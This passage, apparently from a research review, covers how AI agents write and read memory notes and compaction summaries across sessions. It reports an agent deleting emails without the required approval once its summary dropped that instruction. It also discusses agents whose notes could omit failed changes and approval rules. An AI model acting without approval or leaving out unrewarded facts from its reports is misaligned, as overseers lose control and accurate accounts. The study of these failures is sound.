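Liu's explanation is that an agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. Until then it has only scattered observations, and a writer that doesn't know which ones matter leaves most of them out. A longer note has room for some of them. Cognition described much the same problem in ordinary software work when it complained that its model "didn't know what it didn't know."

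The easy worlds support this explanation. In the 13 worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol with full memory reached the goal within two lives, the chain lost 0.03 points. In the 23 worlds where the full-memory model needed more than four lives or never succeeded, the chain lost 1.01 points. When the model could work out the rules quickly, it passed them on almost intact in its notes.

### When the writer knew and left it out

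Those easy worlds favour the writer, because there are few facts and all of them help to reach the goal. The writer omits information much more often when it is an instruction buried in a long history.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it to wait for the user's approval before acting. With the full conversation in context, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. When a session passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it and continued from the summary. The summary left out the instruction to wait in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent then deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and the summary lacked the instruction in 28 of those.

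The instruction was in the writer's context, and the agent's behaviour had been consistent with it until then, so the writer probably knew about it. In a broader test of several summarising methods, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. Survival depended heavily on the length of the agent's history. In one set of histories, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, and the rate fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens.

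*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in stronger models. In one task, models had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

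These omissions barely affected the benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when the researchers forced them to summarise more often, because they could reread their own code from the disk. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on a benchmark of reproducing research papers when it summarised most often and about 0.60 when it summarised less often.

We would expect training that rewards only results to produce summaries that keep what affects the score and drop the rest. If the billing agent had learned to summarise this way, its notes would record that the refunds code needs the same fix and omit that accounting must approve any change to the export. But such summaries could have another cause. Wang and colleagues point out that compaction methods are designed to keep the task going, so they favour objectives, progress and next steps. Human summaries probably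 have the same emphasis, and a base model could have learned it from them.

The omitted instructions were not hard to find. When Wang and colleagues added a separate step that extracted the user's constraints and attached them to the summary, over 90% of them survived. A prompt that only told the summariser to look out for constraints helped less and kept fewer than 40% in long everyday conversations.

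All of these are compaction summaries, which training can reward, but an omission lowers that reward only if it affects the result.

### When the reader misuses the note

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests whether an agent acts on information from earlier sessions. For instance, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay the right amount in a later one. To make sure the agent can get the amount only from memory, the researchers' software checks that the amount appears neither in the later session's inputs nor in the database at the start.

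They also count a session as successful only if its goal was unmet when the session began and met when it ended. They added this rule because some agents paid the refund too early, in the session where the customer first discussed it, so later sessions seemed to succeed without doing anything.

With no memory, GPT-4.1 mini failed every task that depended on an earlier session. On the simplest of these tasks, the various kinds of memory raised its success rate to between 55% and 100%. The harder tasks involved a value that had changed between sessions. In one set-up, software searched the old sessions and gave the agent the passages most similar to the new request. The correct, latest value was among those passages in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. (A human check found that the automatic count sometimes missed cases of use, so the true number may be a little higher.)

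The retrieved passages often contained both the old value and the new one, with nothing to show which was current. When a model instead rewrote a running summary after every session, success on these tasks ranged from 70% to 100%. Some reading errors are therefore easier for the writer to prevent than for the reader to avoid. If the billing agent abandons one plan for another, it should remove the old plan from its file or mark it as abandoned.

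A reader may also have good reason not to act on a note. In a small test with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 75% of the changed-value tasks, while the three models in the main study succeeded on all of them. Opus 4.8 quoted the correct refund amount but sometimes asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying it, because the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim.

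KC and Budathoki read through failed repairs and found successors that made the opposite mistake, trusting their predecessor's interpretation too much and following it down an unproductive path.

Mishra and Mishra also calculate what memory is worth for its cost:

$$\frac{S_{\text{with memory}}-S_{\text{without memory}}}{\text{cost}_{\text{with memory}}-\text{cost}_{\text{without memory}}}$$

On the simplest customer-support tasks, a store of extracted facts raised success from 0% to 100% for an extra \$0.0002 per session. Supplying full transcripts cost an extra \$0.0008. In all three domains tested, transcripts were 2.7 to 3.9 times less cost-effective than the best alternative. These figures are useful to developers, who pay for the tokens, but they don't measure how much reward the model gives up by writing notes.

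### When every session rewrites the notes

On a long project, dozens of sessions may each edit the same progress file. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repeated rewriting in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. They then gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a written set of lessons after each.

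After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 used these lessons on the same 19 puzzles and solved only about 54% of them. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its detailed results show 10 puzzles solved. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved 18.

The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, since the researchers chose puzzles the model had just solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They later ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times. The model solved 58.5% on an average attempt without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. That 20-point loss is still large, given that the model wrote the notes from correct answers.

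In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested which step did the harm, using new puzzles from the same families. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of them with no memory and 76.6% when it could read the original solutions. It solved 43.2% when it kept rewriting its lessons, and 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them. Deleting old lessons was therefore less harmful than rewording them.

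*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about these experiments, shows how a lesson can get worse. The task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. GPT-5 mini's first version of the lesson gives maximum size as an example of what to look for. After 50 rounds, the lesson refers to "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer mentions size. The model dropped the detail that made the lesson usable even though it had the solutions available, so this is closer to an omission than to a failure to understand.

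The solver also used the lessons poorly. After ten rounds of rewriting, the researchers used an automatic method to improve the solver's prompt. The best prompt included instructions to treat the lessons as tentative hints and to ignore them when they conflicted with the solver's own reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% without any change to the lessons.

These results and Liu's both favour keeping the original record, but saving it to a file may not be enough. Salle and colleagues wrote each agent's full history to disk before every summary and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve results on any of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In Liu's experiments the record was already in the agent's context, so the agent didn't have to decide whether to open a file.

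### What a short-sighted reward can explain

An agent can't write down a rule it hasn't worked out, no matter how its training rewards notes. Credit for later episodes might encourage it to investigate more, as LaMer's training seems to have done. But the agent's lack of understanding isn't evidence that it neglects its successor.

A successor's misreading of a note also isn't evidence that training rewarded only the current episode. The successor reads the note during its own episode, where using a good note well can raise its reward. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to read notes, as long as some training tasks begin with them.

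Such a reward could plausibly lead an agent to leave things out of its notes. The billing agent gets no reward for mentioning the failed database change, and a length penalty gives it slightly more reward for leaving the change out.

A length penalty could also worsen the notes of a writer that hasn't yet understood its task. In the Liu worlds that were hardest for GPT-6.1 Sol, successors scored 3.83 with notes of up to 1,500 characters and 1.65 with notes of up to 300. The longer notes probably carried observations that a later agent could interpret. An agent penalized for length might drop those observations first, because it can't explain why they matter.

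None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning makes models omit more from their notes. The studies used finished models and didn't vary how those models had been trained. In all of them, a prompt or a fixed procedure called for the notes, so the model never had to decide whether to write one. The small losses in Liu's easy worlds suggest that finished models can write down what they know when someone asks and the facts are few, but the studies didn't test whether the models would write equally careful notes unasked.

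To measure omission directly, researchers could build on Liu's method of grading notes. Liu gives a reader only the note, then tests it with a multiple-choice question for each fact about a world. If the writer answered the same questions just before writing the note, researchers could separate facts it didn't know from facts it left out. They could repeat the test at several checkpoints during reinforcement learning.

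Studies would have to report how useful the notes are to a successor separately from the share of the model's knowledge that the notes leave out. Suppose a model knows four of eight facts before reinforcement learning and writes down three, and afterwards knows seven and writes down four. Its notes have become more useful to a successor, but the share of its knowledge that they leave out has risen from 25% to 43%.
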